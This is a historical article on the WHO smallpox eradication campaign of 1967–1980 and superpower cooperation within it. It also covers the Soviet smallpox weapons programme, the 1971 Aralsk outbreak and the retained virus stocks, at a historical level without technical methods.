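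The two laboratories rejected 64 per cent of the batches they tested in 1967, 22 per cent in 1969 and 6 per cent in 1973. By 1980 they had tested 2,578 batches. According to the official history, this testing was the WHO's first effective worldwide system for checking the quality of a biological product.

### The faulty Soviet batches

Some Soviet vaccine also failed testing. The official history mentions "a few batches" tested before 1971 but does not specify their number or defects. The failures worried the WHO and the Soviet government because so many countries depended on this supply. After an intensive review of production, Soviet vaccine regularly met the standard.

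The WHO dealt with the problem discreetly. In a confidential memorandum of October 1968, which Manela found in the organisation's archive, Henderson wrote that difficulties with the Soviets should be "resolved quietly and effectively" and not discussed openly. This discretion may have made it easier for Soviet officials to accept outside criticism. It also makes the later published account harder to judge, because Henderson and Ivan Ladnyi, a Soviet official, helped write it and both had reason to be tactful. Even so, "a few" may be accurate.

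In 1968, Soviet vaccine producers took part in an unusually open exchange of methods. That March, the WHO brought together specialists from the Soviet Union, the United States, Canada, Czechoslovakia and the Netherlands to write a production manual. After meeting in Geneva, they visited the Moscow Research Institute for Viral Preparations and Wyeth Laboratories in Philadelphia, where they watched the vaccine being made and examined production records. Svetlana Marennikova and V. N. Milushin of the Soviet Union joined the final meeting at Wyeth.

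The Lister Institute in London, then the leading laboratory in the field, refused to let the specialists visit because it financed some of its research by selling vaccine and feared for its trade secrets. In this case, commercial interests restricted the exchange more than the Cold War did. The institute did allow Colin Kaplan, its head of vaccine production, to advise the specialists, who based much of the first draft on Lister methods.

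Other countries besides the Soviet Union also produced faulty vaccine. Several Swiss batches failed in 1972, some Canadian ones were too weak in 1974, and early in the campaign some American vaccine for jet injectors was below strength. Producers corrected these faults once the WHO told them the test results. Independent testing mattered because even experienced laboratories could not always detect their own failures.

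### A yearly promise

In May 1967 Dmitry Venediktov, head of the Soviet delegation to the Assembly, told Henderson that Moscow could not formally promise vaccine for more than one year at a time. By Henderson's later account, which Manela reports, Venediktov added that this mattered less than it seemed, because laboratories were likely to meet a production quota every year once it was in the Soviet economic plan.

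The Soviet state set production quotas and allocated materials to producers. Quotas tended to carry over from one plan to the next unless someone had a reason to change them. Making vaccine for foreign countries could therefore become a regular part of a laboratory's work, without a buyer or a new international appeal each year. The government could still send the vaccine elsewhere, so the quota was not a binding commitment to the WHO.

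Most other industrialised countries had less to offer. Their laboratories were small, and many made only liquid vaccine. Some donors waited for a request before starting production. Manela writes that only the Soviet Union could produce vaccine on the scale the campaign required. That was fair in 1967, but by the mid-1970s India was also making more than 100 million doses a year.

WHO records offer a partial check on Venediktov's assurance. When the Intensified Programme began, the WHO was counting on a Soviet pledge of 25 million doses a year. But it received only 15.8 million doses from all donors in 1967, 24.9 million in 1968 and 21.4 million in 1969, so the Soviet Union cannot have delivered 25 million through the WHO in any of those years. This later pledge may be why some accounts describe the Soviet offer of 1958 as annual.

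Soviet laboratories may still have met their quotas. National campaigns were getting organised and needed less vaccine than they would later, and Moscow was also supplying India and other countries directly. From 1967 to 1979 it gave the WHO more than 240 million doses, about 19 million a year. Venediktov was right that the supply would continue, but the WHO received somewhat less than it had planned for.

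A quota also did not ensure that the vaccine was good or convenient to use. According to the official history, governments in most countries ordered a set number of doses from their laboratories, which found it cheapest to dry the vaccine in large containers. Of the containers labelled with a number of doses, more than 70 per cent held at least 100. A vaccinator in a small village had to throw much of the vaccine away or keep using it as it lost strength. The 1968 manual recommended containers of 15 to 25 doses.

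Even with the Soviet gifts, the WHO had little vaccine in reserve until 1973. In 1972 smallpox spread through Iran, Iraq and Syria, which together asked for 17 million doses. When the outbreak reached Yugoslavia, the WHO sent the half million doses remaining in its cold store and appealed for more. No national programme had to stop for lack of vaccine, but at times some had only enough for another week or two.

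## How the WHO Smallpox Eradication Unit worked with both superpowers, 1967–1980

The Soviet Union had proposed the programme and thought a Russian should lead it, so it objected to having an American, Henderson, as chief of the Smallpox Eradication Unit. Henderson needed Soviet vaccine and was apprehensive before he spoke with Dmitry Venediktov, the Soviet deputy health minister, in May 1967. Venediktov told him that supplies were likely to continue. In Henderson's 1998 account, which Manela retells, Venediktov also said "we have checked you out", told him that Moscow now considered him honest, a good scientist and interested only in eradicating smallpox, and promised its "full support".

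The quotation comes from Henderson's memory of a conversation three decades earlier, but later events are consistent with it. The Soviet Union kept sending vaccine and proposed its own doctors for the programme. Henderson took care to credit the Soviet Union with starting the campaign, which addressed the complaint behind the original objection.

### The people in Geneva

For most of the campaign the unit had ten staff: four doctors, an administrative officer, a technical officer and four secretaries. According to *The Intensified Smallpox Eradication Programme, 1967-1980*, the WHO never had more than 150 professional staff working on smallpox worldwide, and they helped guide as many as 150,000 workers. The unit asked for more headquarters staff, but the WHO refused, partly because member states wanted to keep headquarters small.

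The unit tried to answer every question from the field within 48 hours. Official procedure made this nearly impossible because letters in both directions had to pass through a regional office and the WHO's representative in the country. A letter and its reply usually took several months. The unit therefore arranged for field staff to send copies of important messages straight to Geneva, and it sent copies of its replies straight back. When Uganda ran short of vaccine, the unit dealt with the problem within days, while a telex through official channels took eight or nine weeks.

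Henderson led the unit until 1977, but several of his colleagues and superiors came from the Soviet Union or its allies. Karel Raška, the Czechoslovak who had resisted the budget cuts of 1966, headed the unit's division until early 1970. The official history singles him out among the division's directors for his active support.

Isao Arita of Japan had worked on smallpox for the WHO longer than Henderson. *Smallpox and its Eradication*, the official history by Fenner, Henderson and colleagues, gives two versions of his early career. Its staff list says he advised Liberia from 1963 to 1965 and then came to Geneva, while the career notes at the front of the book put him in western Africa in 1962–1963 and at headquarters from 1964. He succeeded Henderson as chief in 1977 and ran the unit throughout the final certification of eradication.

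Ivan Ladnyi, a Soviet physician, advised several African countries on smallpox for the WHO from 1965 to 1971. He returned in 1976 as the Assistant Director-General responsible for communicable diseases, so a Soviet official was above the unit's chief when smallpox transmission ended. The unit had little contact with Ladnyi's predecessors in that post, although another Assistant Director-General, Milton Siegel, who was responsible for administration and finance until 1971, had actively supported the programme.

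The unit seems to have kept a post for a Soviet doctor. The staff list gives no nationalities, but the names suggest that three Soviet doctors served in succession: Nikolaevskij (1967–1971), Slepushkin (1971–1976) and Gromyko (1977–1983). No source mentions an agreement to reserve the post, though one would have let Moscow regularly observe the unit's work.

### Briefings, embassies and candidates

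Before each Assembly, Henderson met the American and Soviet delegations to report on the programme's progress. By Manela's account, he relied on them to keep smallpox on the agenda so that he could raise problems there and embarrass delegates from countries where smallpox was endemic and too little progress had been made. The WHO could not compel a government to act, so criticism in front of other member states was one of the few ways it could apply pressure.

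Between Assemblies, Henderson asked American and Soviet diplomats in endemic countries to press uncooperative health officials, both in national ministries and in the WHO's own regional offices. Regional directors may have been especially open to such pressure because they needed member states' votes to be re-elected. Manela gives no example of an embassy changing an official's mind, so it is unclear how well the method worked.

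Access to both powers' diplomats helped the unit in countries where one power was unwelcome. Henderson told the US government broadcaster VOA (2009) that Somalia had been hiding smallpox cases and that "we got our reports from the Russian embassy". *The Intensified Programme, 1967-1980* supports his first claim, listing Somalia in 1976 among the governments that suppressed reports of smallpox. It attributes the later correction of such reports to governments "and other sources", without naming an embassy.

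The Soviet Union also wanted more of its own people in the programme. According to CSIS, Henderson went to Moscow to help review the candidates. This may have been the visit he described to a senior WHO colleague in July 1967, two months after his conversation with Venediktov. Henderson and Venediktov continued to vet Soviet candidates together.

Vetting mattered because the programme often received unsuitable staff. In its early years, many came from other WHO projects that were going badly or where they had not performed well. The unit required everyone to spend at least a third of their time in the field and checked their daily diaries where necessary. By reviewing Soviet candidates in advance, Henderson could presumably reject weak ones without a public refusal, while Moscow still got the posts it wanted.

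Henderson handled other disagreements in the same way. In a confidential memorandum of October 1968 to Raška, then head of the communicable disease division, he asked colleagues to settle difficulties with the Soviets quietly, saying he wanted to avoid straining the relationship. He called relations with the Soviets "most satisfactory" and expected "time and persistence" to resolve any remaining issues.

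### The laboratories in Atlanta and Moscow

Field staff could usually recognise smallpox by its rash, but they sent samples from suspected cases to Geneva for laboratory confirmation, using kits that the WHO supplied. They put each sample in a glass vial, the vial in a metal container, and the metal container in a cardboard one, with two copies of a form describing the patient.

In Geneva a secretary, Celia Sands, opened the outer container, removed one copy of the form and logged the sample. Once a week the unit sent the samples by air, alternately to the CDC in Atlanta and the Moscow Research Institute for Viral Preparations. Each laboratory reported its results to Geneva by telex or telephone, and the unit passed them on to the country concerned.

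According to the official history, shipments alternated between the two laboratories to avoid overburdening either one. This also had a political advantage, since neither superpower controlled all the diagnoses. However, because each shipment went to only one laboratory, neither could check the other's results.

The arrangement relied on packaging that was not always secure. Some countries sent samples in envelopes or small boxes that were only partly sealed, and Sands opened these at an ordinary desk in an open room. The unit's staff were revaccinated every year, and nobody in Geneva caught smallpox. Such casual handling became unacceptable after 1978, when virus travelled through an air duct in a laboratory in Birmingham, England, and infected a person in another room.

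Both government-run laboratories received material from all over the world that could contain live variola, and they regularly exchanged samples and results. Sandakhchiev recalls in *We'd Better Think Twice Before Eradicating All Smallpox Virus Stocks* that even as the two centres collaborated, the United States and the Soviet Union suspected each other of misusing such research.

### Who paid

International spending on the campaign from 1967 to 1979 came to about $98 million, twice the $48.5 million that the WHO had forecast in 1966. According to *The Intensified Programme, 1967-1980*, 38 per cent came from donations through the special account, 34 per cent from the WHO's regular budget, 25 per cent from bilateral aid and about 3 per cent from other United Nations bodies. The five largest government donors gave the following amounts in addition to their compulsory WHO contributions.

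| Donor | Cash to the WHO | Goods to the WHO | Bilateral aid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $6.3 million | $1.3 million | $17.4 million | $25.0 million |
| Sweden | $15.4 million | $0.3 million | $0 | $15.7 million |
| Soviet Union | $0 | $3.5 million | $5.3 million | $8.8 million |
| Netherlands | $2.6 million | $0.2 million | less than $0.1 million | $2.8 million |
| Canada | $1.3 million | $1.2 million | less than $0.1 million | $2.5 million |

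Most of the American $25 million never passed through the WHO, although Manela describes it as direct payments to the programme's account. The largest part was bilateral aid, mainly for the campaign in western and central Africa. Sweden gave the WHO more than twice as much cash as the United States. The Soviet Union gave no cash to the special account, and the value recorded for its vaccine was low.

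Both superpowers also paid for the smallpox campaign through WHO's regular budget. In 1967 the United States supplied about a third of that budget and the Soviet Union about a seventh. If those shares had applied throughout the campaign, the United States would have contributed another $11 million, for a total of about $36 million, and the Soviet Union another $5 million, for a total of about $14 million.

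CSIS gives a different figure for American aid, $32 million, which may include aid from before 1967. The accounts published by the commission that certified eradication also included aid from before that year.

The superpowers' support did not make the programme financially secure. Large cash donations began only in 1974, when Sweden made the first of its donations for India, which eventually totalled more than $9 million. Sweden, Norway and Denmark together gave over $5 million for Bangladesh. The United States spent almost $2 million leasing helicopters in Ethiopia between 1974 and 1977, and AID gave the special account another $3 million for the Ethiopian programme.

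In February 1976 Ethiopia was the only country known to have smallpox, but Henderson wrote that "we simply don't have the money" to continue there beyond April or May. He had expected donors to be more generous with eradication so close. According to the official history, programme staff had to appeal personally, and often repeatedly, for every contribution.

The unit kept a small reserve by taking advantage of the WHO's accounting rules. Unspent money from the regular budget did not carry over to the next year, but cash in the special account did. During the year, the unit spent from the special account. In December, if a regional office had not used all its smallpox money, the unit charged some of those expenses to the leftover funds and returned the cash to the special account.

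### How smooth the cooperation was

In his 1998 account, Henderson recalled only one Cold War dispute in the programme, concerning the Soviet dissident writer Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn. Late in the campaign, a Swedish physician working as a consultant circulated a passage from Solzhenitsyn's novel *The First Circle* on the importance of completing the "final inch" of a scientific task. The phrase became popular among staff searching for the last cases in the Horn of Africa.

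The novel is about imprisoned scientists who work for Stalin's regime in return for better living conditions. Ladnyi insisted that the programme's final report mention neither Solzhenitsyn nor the quotation, and his co-authors left both out. Henderson called this "the only real failure" in a highly satisfactory collaboration.

It is not certain which document this was. Manela calls it the final report and Ladnyi its co-author. This fits the official history of 1988, which lists Ladnyi as one of its five authors, better than the certification commission's report of December 1979. If it was the 1988 history, the dispute took place after eradication and could not have affected the campaign.

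Manela suspects that Henderson overstated how smoothly the two countries worked together because he was keen to present the programme as a model. Manela thinks the archives show a relationship "more fraught and fragile" than Henderson remembered. Henderson's own 1968 memorandum supports this criticism, because in it he told colleagues not to discuss difficulties openly. One serious difficulty was the faulty vaccine.

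The cooperation seems to have been fraught but never close to collapse. Manela describes an objection to Henderson's appointment, problems with vaccine quality and a need for discretion, but no occasion when either government threatened to withdraw. However, settling problems quietly would have left fewer of them on record, so the archives in Geneva may not show how serious the disagreements became.

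The official history records much more conflict between the unit and the rest of the WHO than between the unit and either superpower. One regional office assigned a well-qualified doctor to a different programme after the unit had spent months recruiting him for smallpox work. In 1970 Henderson estimated that the Americas could use at most $300,000 a year of the $569,000 budgeted for smallpox there. The regional director wanted something in exchange for giving up the surplus, and Candau left the allocation unchanged. In January 1975 Henderson complained that the WHO had cut its smallpox allocations by 29 per cent while asking donors for more. These disputes were about budgets and authority and had little to do with the Cold War.

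### How neutral the WHO was

Manela considers the WHO a neutral space in which the superpowers could set aside their rivalry. Yet the United States contributed more to its budget than any other country and paid Henderson's salary throughout his time in Geneva. Senior WHO officials had wanted an American chief partly because they thought the United States should lead and pay for a programme it was demanding.

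The unit also drew on American work for its methods. It adapted its 1967 handbook from a manual written for the American-supported campaign in western and central Africa. The only specialised training course in the early years was at CDC, though few WHO staff attended it.

The African campaign was largely an American operation within a worldwide WHO plan, although African governments paid their own staff. CDC also had considerable freedom elsewhere. Its director, David Sencer, later diverted staff and money to smallpox work in Bangladesh, and few people in Washington questioned him. The Soviet Union was also unwilling to put all its aid under WHO control and sent most of its vaccine directly to other governments.

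The WHO therefore depended on American money and expertise, but the United States did not control it. The Assembly had rejected both superpowers' preferred budgets in 1966. In Geneva, Henderson worked under a Czechoslovak division head and later a Soviet Assistant Director-General. The unit divided the laboratory work between the United States and the Soviet Union and distributed donated vaccine as the WHO's own. These arrangements were balanced enough for the Soviet Union to keep taking part.

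The WHO was neutral between Washington and Moscow, but in 1966 the People's Republic of China, East Germany, North Korea and communist Vietnam were not yet members or had no direct representation. The WHO could not communicate officially with their governments until the 1970s. For several years these states were therefore outside the eradication programme, which the Soviet Union had proposed, and the WHO could not verify whether they were free of smallpox.

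### The last cases and certification

Smallpox transmission ended in Brazil in April 1971 and in Indonesia and Afghanistan in 1972. That same year, however, refugees returning after the war of independence carried smallpox back into Bangladesh, and travellers from South Africa started an epidemic in Botswana. The WHO also confirmed that smallpox had become endemic again in Iran and Iraq.

By September 1973 smallpox remained endemic only in Bangladesh, India, Nepal, Pakistan and Ethiopia. The four Asian countries employed tens of thousands of health workers to search for cases and contain outbreaks. Henderson told VOA that the searches in India eventually reached 90 per cent of houses in ten days. *Lessons and Benefits* dates the end of transmission to 1974 in Pakistan and 1975 in India, Nepal and Bangladesh, although VOA dates the decisive Indian campaign to 1977.

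The programme then moved staff and money to Ethiopia, where variola minor was spreading across a large, thinly populated area with few roads and widespread fighting. Staff contained the last Ethiopian outbreak in the Ogaden desert in August 1976, but refugees from the civil war had carried the disease into Somalia. The last naturally occurring case was there on 26 October 1977, almost eleven years after the Intensified Programme began and two years after Johnson's target of 1975.

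Health authorities had to be confident that no hidden transmission remained before they gave up vaccination, and an absence of reported cases did not prove this. The WHO therefore required at least two years of close surveillance after a country's last case, followed by an inspection by an independent international commission. These inspections began in 1973. By 1978–1979, 29 countries in Africa and Asia still had to be certified, and the Horn of Africa and China were the last areas to complete the process. The WHO did not have adequate communication with every country until 1979.

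A Global Commission then reviewed all the evidence. According to the career notes by Fenner and colleagues, Frank Fenner, an Australian professor, chaired the commission and Henderson was a member. Henderson was therefore helping to judge the results of a programme he had led, but he was one of several members, and the commission could draw on the inspections that other specialists had carried out in each country.

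In December 1979 the commission concluded that smallpox had been eradicated worldwide and that there was no evidence it would return as an endemic disease. The World Health Assembly endorsed its findings in May 1980, and VOA dates the formal declaration to 8 May. Some accounts therefore give 1979 as the year of certification and others 1980.

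## The secret Soviet smallpox weapons programme

While Soviet doctors and vaccine were helping to end smallpox, scientists working for the defence ministry were developing the smallpox virus as a weapon. A Russian president has admitted that the Soviet Union had an illegal biological weapons programme, and former participants have described its work on smallpox. Historians have had almost no access to Soviet military archives, and it remains unclear when the work produced a usable weapon, how much Soviet public health officials knew, and whether any of the virus came from the eradication campaign.

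### The weapons institutes

*The 1971 Smallpox Epidemic in Aralsk, Kazakhstan* (Tucker and Zilinskas, 2002) traces the Soviet programme to a secret decree of 1928. In 1954 the defence ministry took over an institute at Zagorsk (now Sergiyev Posad), near Moscow, where researchers at first looked for better ways to immunise people against smallpox. In the 1960s they received orders to develop weapons from viruses, including variola. Tucker and Zilinskas think offensive work on smallpox may have begun in the 1950s and was definitely under way in the 1960s. It therefore overlapped with the eradication campaign.

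The military tested biological weapons on Vozrozhdeniye, an island in the Aral Sea between the Kazakh and Uzbek republics. Scientists first worked there in the summers of 1936 and 1937. The government reopened the site in 1952 and had built a large testing complex by 1954.

In 1972 the Soviet leadership greatly expanded the programme. It put the military side under a new directorate of the defence ministry, headed until 1985 by General Smirnov, who had become minister of health in 1947. It also built a second network, Biopreparat, disguised as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. By the late 1980s about 60,000 people worked in the programme. Biopreparat's centre for virus research was Vector, at Koltsovo in Siberia. Zilinskas lists Zagorsk, Vector and the island among the main offensive facilities of the 1980s.

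### How good the evidence is

The best-known witness is Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's chief scientist and first deputy director, who defected to the United States in 1992 and published a memoir, *Biohazard*, in 1999. He joined the programme in the mid-1970s, so he could describe its later work from experience but knew its earlier history only from others. Much of the later writing relies on him. For example, Tucker and Zilinskas cite his memoir for the order that set Zagorsk to work on variola, so their account does not independently confirm that order.

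Witnesses also differ on dates. *Smallpox in the Post-Eradication Era* reports Alibek's claim that the Soviet Union expanded its research in the 1980s and eventually made smallpox into a weapon, but cautions that very little is known about the extent or outcome of this work. Sergei Popov, who worked in Biopreparat's laboratories for more than 16 years, dates a smallpox weapon to the early 1970s. His claim appears in one of the expert comments on *The 1971 Smallpox Epidemic in Aralsk, Kazakhstan* that Tucker and Zilinskas gathered in 2002. Both could be right, since Popov also describes later efforts to improve the weapon.

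Jonathan Tucker's *Scourge* (2001) covers both the eradication campaign and the weapons programme, but he finished it before the main evidence on a suspected weapons accident at Aralsk became public. The fullest history is Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas's *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), with separate chapters on the island and on Vector. The Federation of American Scientists' notice of the book, *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, quotes its judgement that the Soviet programme after 1972 was unlike any other country's because it used genetic manipulation. Leitenberg and Zilinskas's book is more reliable than any single memoir because they could compare witnesses, but they too had to rely heavily on interviews.

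Official Russian admissions carry more weight because they damaged the country's reputation. In April 1992 President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that the biological weapons programme had continued for some 20 years in violation of the treaty banning such weapons, and he ordered it closed. In Tucker and Zilinskas's account, he referred to the programme as a whole and did not mention smallpox.

### The outbreak at Aralsk

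In September 1971 doctors diagnosed smallpox in Aralsk, a port of about 50,000 people on the northern shore of the Aral Sea. The Soviet Union had reported no cases since 1961. Health workers vaccinated nearly everyone in the city in less than two weeks, isolated hundreds of people and stopped almost all travel in and out. Ten people had caught the disease. The seven survivors had all been vaccinated, but the three who died, a woman of 23 and two babies, had not.

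Soviet authorities kept the outbreak secret, although international agreement required them to report it to the WHO. The WHO's official history, which Ladnyi helped write, therefore gives 1961 as the year of the last importation into the Soviet Union. The outbreak became widely known only in 2002, when Tucker and Zilinskas published a translation of the secret medical report from 1971.

All the later cases stemmed from one household. The first patient was a 24-year-old fisheries scientist who had just returned from a voyage on a research ship, the *Lev Berg*. Her nine-year-old brother fell ill about two weeks after her return. The Soviet investigators concluded that she had caught smallpox in a port on the Aral Sea. In May 2002 Alan Zelicoff, a physician at Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico, interviewed her by telephone, and she disputed much of their account.

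| Question | Soviet report, 1971 | First patient, 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Did she go ashore? | Yes, on 29 July, 31 July and 4 August | No, only men could leave the ship |
| When did she fall ill? | 6 August, at sea | 11 or 12 August, at home |
| Was anyone else on board ill? | A friend, one day earlier, though another passage reports no other illness | No |
| How bad was her rash? | Mild | It covered her whole body |

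Smallpox symptoms usually appeared 11 to 15 days after infection. If she fell ill on 6 August, she probably caught it before the ship reached the first of the three ports. If she fell ill on 11 or 12 August, she caught it around the end of July. Zelicoff calculates that the ship was probably south of Vozrozhdeniye on about 30 July, and the wind there usually blew from the north (RFE/RL 2002). He concludes that she breathed in virus from a weapons test.

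But Ronald Atlas and Richard Clover, who also commented on the study, point out that the port visits of 29 and 31 July fit the later date of illness just as well. It is therefore impossible to tell from the dates alone whether she caught smallpox at sea or ashore. The answer depends largely on whether her memory after 31 years is more reliable than the secret report, which contradicts itself.

The strongest evidence for a weapons test comes from Pyotr Burgasov, a former Soviet deputy minister of health and chief sanitary physician. In November 2001 he told a Moscow newspaper that the military had been testing smallpox on the island when a research ship came within 15 kilometres, inside a 40-kilometre exclusion zone. A woman on deck caught the disease and took it home to Aralsk. Burgasov said he had told Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, who ordered that "not another word be said about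 it".

Burgasov is a poor witness in some respects. He said that everyone infected had died, but seven of the ten survived. He had also publicly defended a false explanation for a later weapons accident in Sverdlovsk, in which anthrax killed dozens of people. The science writer Wendy Orent still argued for believing him in a newspaper article (Orent, 2002). Her view is reasonable because this time Burgasov was contradicting the official version and admitting his own part in a cover-up.

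Specialists still disagree about the cause. Popov and Peter Jahrling, a scientist at the United States Army's infectious disease institute, accept that it was a weapons test. Jack Woodall, an epidemiologist, thinks there is too little evidence to tell whether the virus came from a test or a port. He doubts that it could have remained infectious over 15 kilometres with the technology of 1971, and notes that smallpox was spreading from Afghanistan into Iran at the time. He also suggests that the woman might have forgotten receiving contaminated cloth that someone else had bought for her ashore.

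In the Herald-Standard's June 2002 news report *Research suggests smallpox killed three in Russia*, Henderson suggested that the disease could have come naturally from Afghanistan. In his written comment on the study, however, he accepted that a test was a possible cause and treated the outbreak as further evidence of the Soviet weapons work.

The Soviet investigators had also considered two routes of infection that did not involve the ship's ports. A team of dock workers had returned to Aralsk from Termez, a port on the Afghan border, but only on 29 or 30 August, after the first two people had fallen ill. The investigators found no evidence that infected traders or goods had reached the family through the local market.

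Zelicoff also suggested that the virus might have been an unusually dangerous strain, because several vaccinated people fell ill and the three deaths were from a rare, severe form of the disease. Most of the other commentators were unconvinced. Ten cases are too few to support that conclusion, many Aralsk residents had never had a successful vaccination, and protection from childhood vaccination fades. Mass vaccination and quarantine also stopped the outbreak. A test could have caused the outbreak even if the strain was ordinary.

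A weapons test is the more likely explanation, because Burgasov and the first patient independently placed her infection at sea. It remains unproven, since both were recalling events from three decades earlier. Jahrling proposed settling the question by comparing virus samples or preserved tissue from the outbreak with the strains then circulating in Afghanistan. The samples had probably gone to the Moscow Research Institute for Viral Preparations, whose collection later moved to Vector, and tissue from the victims might also survive.

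### Whether the campaign supplied a weapons strain

The claim that the weapons programme used a strain from the campaign comes mainly from Alibek. He wrote in his memoir that Soviet doctors helping to fight smallpox in India brought back the strain that the military later adopted. He joined the programme after this is supposed to have happened, so he must have learned of it from colleagues or internal records.

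The Soviet military could have obtained variola virus through the eradication campaign. The Moscow institute received samples from the campaign and openly studied variola strains it had collected from many countries. Svetlana Marennikova, one of its leading smallpox specialists, and a colleague published a comparison of such strains in 1971. Public health laboratories had good reasons to do this work, so it is not evidence that they passed virus to the military.

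The military did not need the campaign to obtain variola. The Moscow outbreak of 1959 and importations from Afghanistan had already brought the virus into the country, and the institute at Zagorsk had been studying smallpox since the 1950s. Even if Alibek is right about India, the doctors may have been there under a bilateral agreement rather than for the WHO.

Alibek's claim is therefore plausible but unproven, because it relies on later recollection rather than on records tracing the virus from a patient to a weapons institute. There is even less support for the broader suggestion that the WHO's laboratory network was a cover for collecting weapons strains.

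### What Zhdanov and other health officials knew

Zhdanov later had a senior role in a body connected with weapons research. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the Soviet Council of Ministers set up an Interagency Science and Technology Council on Molecular Biology and Genetics in 1972. Its members included representatives of the defence and health ministries, the arms industry and the Academy of Sciences. Orent names Zhdanov as its chairman in her book *Plague* (2004). She had earlier worked with Igor Domaradskij, a former deputy chairman of the council, on his memoir, so her information probably came from him.

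The extent to which the council directed weapons research is less certain. An encyclopedia article, *Yuri Ovchinnikov (biochemist)*, calls it the "nerve centre" of the programme and says it had a coded postal address. The council was secret and had members from the defence ministry, so it very likely had a military purpose. But the defence ministry and Biopreparat ran the laboratories, so the council may have planned and coordinated research without controlling what each institute did.

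If Zhdanov chaired the council, he almost certainly knew that the state was using molecular biology to develop weapons. Popov writes that a programme begun in the mid-1970s applied the new methods to variola, so Zhdanov may also have known about the smallpox work. But officials kept the parts of the weapons programme separate. Zelicoff reports that even Vector's director, Lev Sandakhchiev, and his deputy said they had not known about the test near Aralsk. None of the evidence shows that Zhdanov knew about it.

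His position on the council also does not show that he proposed eradication for military reasons. He had been interested in eliminating diseases since the early 1950s, and the council was formed 14 years after his proposal.

The evidence against some other health officials is stronger. After serving as minister of health, Smirnov ran the military programme for years. By his own account, Burgasov suspected that a weapons test had caused the Aralsk outbreak and helped keep it secret while he was a senior public health official. He said he had asked the military to keep trains from stopping at Aralsk, so he was trying to contain the disease as well as hide where it came from.

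The Kazakh officials who fought the outbreak probably knew much less. Tucker and Zilinskas (2002) write in *Release of a Secret Soviet Smallpox Report*, an announcement accompanying the translation, that the officials suspected importation from Afghanistan and did not know about the test site. That is slightly surprising, because the first patient told Zelicoff that local people commonly understood that biological weapons were tested on the island. The officials may have heard the same rumours without knowing that the tests included smallpox.

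Jahrling writes that Nelja Maltseva of the Moscow institute took part in the investigation. At least one scientist at the laboratory that tested samples for the WHO therefore knew of a smallpox outbreak that her government had hidden from the organisation, though she may not have known what caused it. The published evidence on Aralsk does not show that Ladnyi or Dmitry Venediktov, the Soviet officials who worked most closely with Henderson, knew about the outbreak or the weapons work.

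### A treaty without inspections

The United States also had an offensive biological weapons programme until 1969, so both superpowers were developing such weapons during the first years of the Intensified Programme. That November, President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up its offensive work, destroy its stockpiles and limit research to defence. According to Statecraft's *How to Catch a Lab Leak*, the biologist Matthew Meselson was important in persuading Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger.

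The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited the use of biological weapons but not their development or storage. The Biological Weapons Convention later banned those too. *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol* dates the Convention's signing to 10 April 1972 and its entry into force to 26 March 1975. A test near Aralsk in 1971 would therefore not have broken any weapons treaty, although concealing the outbreak broke the rules on reporting disease. Once the Soviet Union ratified the Convention in 1975, its offensive work was illegal.

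The Soviet leadership enlarged its programme at about the time it signed the Biological Weapons Convention. Alibek later wrote that he and his colleagues had not believed the American renunciation and assumed that the United States was only hiding its work better. The Convention had no inspection system, so it gave neither country a way to check whether the other was complying.

The United States learned of the Soviet smallpox work very late. Tucker and Zilinskas reviewed American intelligence assessments from the 1950s to the 1970s and found no firm evidence in them of any Soviet offensive programme. The first information about smallpox seems to have come in 1989 from Vladimir Pasechnik, a scientist who defected to Britain, and the Americans may not have understood the scale of the work until Alibek's defection. American officials had long been suspicious, but while the programme remained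 secret, they had no evidence of smallpox work that could have led them to end the cooperation.

The WHO commissions that certified eradication looked for people with smallpox and had no authority to search military laboratories, so their inspections could not have made up for Soviet secrecy. Their finding that natural transmission had ended was still correct, because the Aralsk outbreak had died out years earlier and was probably not natural. But by concealing the outbreak, the Soviet government had shown that it was willing to withhold the kind of information on which certification depended.

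The anthrax accident at Sverdlovsk in 1979 exposed the same weakness in the Convention. Soviet authorities seized medical records and blamed contaminated meat, and foreign governments could not require access to the suspected military site. Estimates of the death toll range from 66 to 300. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* describes the accident as the only well-documented one in a state weapons programme since the Convention took effect. Tucker and Zilinskas write that the Soviet Union and Russia faced no international sanctions for the wider programme, even after it came to light.

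### How eradication made the weapon more valuable

When the campaign began, smallpox was a less promising weapon than it later became. Many people were immune through vaccination or past infection, and countries had vaccine, trained vaccinators and doctors who could recognise the disease. As eradication succeeded, governments stopped routine vaccination, so new generations grew up without protection while older people's immunity faded. Henderson writes that a single childhood vaccination gives minimal protection against infection after 20 to 30 years.

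Ending vaccination was one of the campaign's main purposes, so the campaign's success left people vulnerable to smallpox. This favoured any state that secretly kept the virus, which could prepare vaccine for its own forces while other countries had no reason to expect an attack. By Alibek's account, Soviet commanders saw eradication as a military opportunity and ordered work on an improved weapon soon after the WHO declared smallpox eradicated in 1980.

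The weapons programme cannot explain why the Soviet Union proposed or supported eradication. Military scientists were already working on variola in the 1960s, when routine vaccination was still widespread and Soviet officials could not be sure that the campaign would succeed. The Soviet population would also lose its immunity once vaccination ended, and smallpox used as a weapon could spread back to it. More likely, the health and defence ministries pursued separate aims and the military later exploited the doctors' success.

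The Soviet weapons work also reduced the savings expected from eradication. By 2002, the American government had ordered enough smallpox vaccine for its whole population because it feared undeclared stocks of the virus.

### The two declared stocks

After eradication, the WHO asked laboratories to destroy their variola or transfer it to an approved centre. In 1981 four countries still held the virus or worked with it: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and South Africa. Since 1984 the WHO has authorised only two stocks, one at CDC in Atlanta and the other originally at the Moscow institute. The Russian stock is now at Vector, a former weapons laboratory. Jahrling dates the move to 1994, while other accounts give 1998 as the official date.

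WHO advisers first recommended destroying both stocks in 1986. The organisation then set deadlines of 1993, 1999 and 2002, but postponed destruction each time. In 2002, after resistance from the United States and Russia, the World Health Assembly allowed both countries to keep the virus temporarily for approved research. Many of the people who had run the eradication campaign disagreed with the two former rivals. Henderson was a leading advocate of destruction, while Jahrling argued for keeping the virus.

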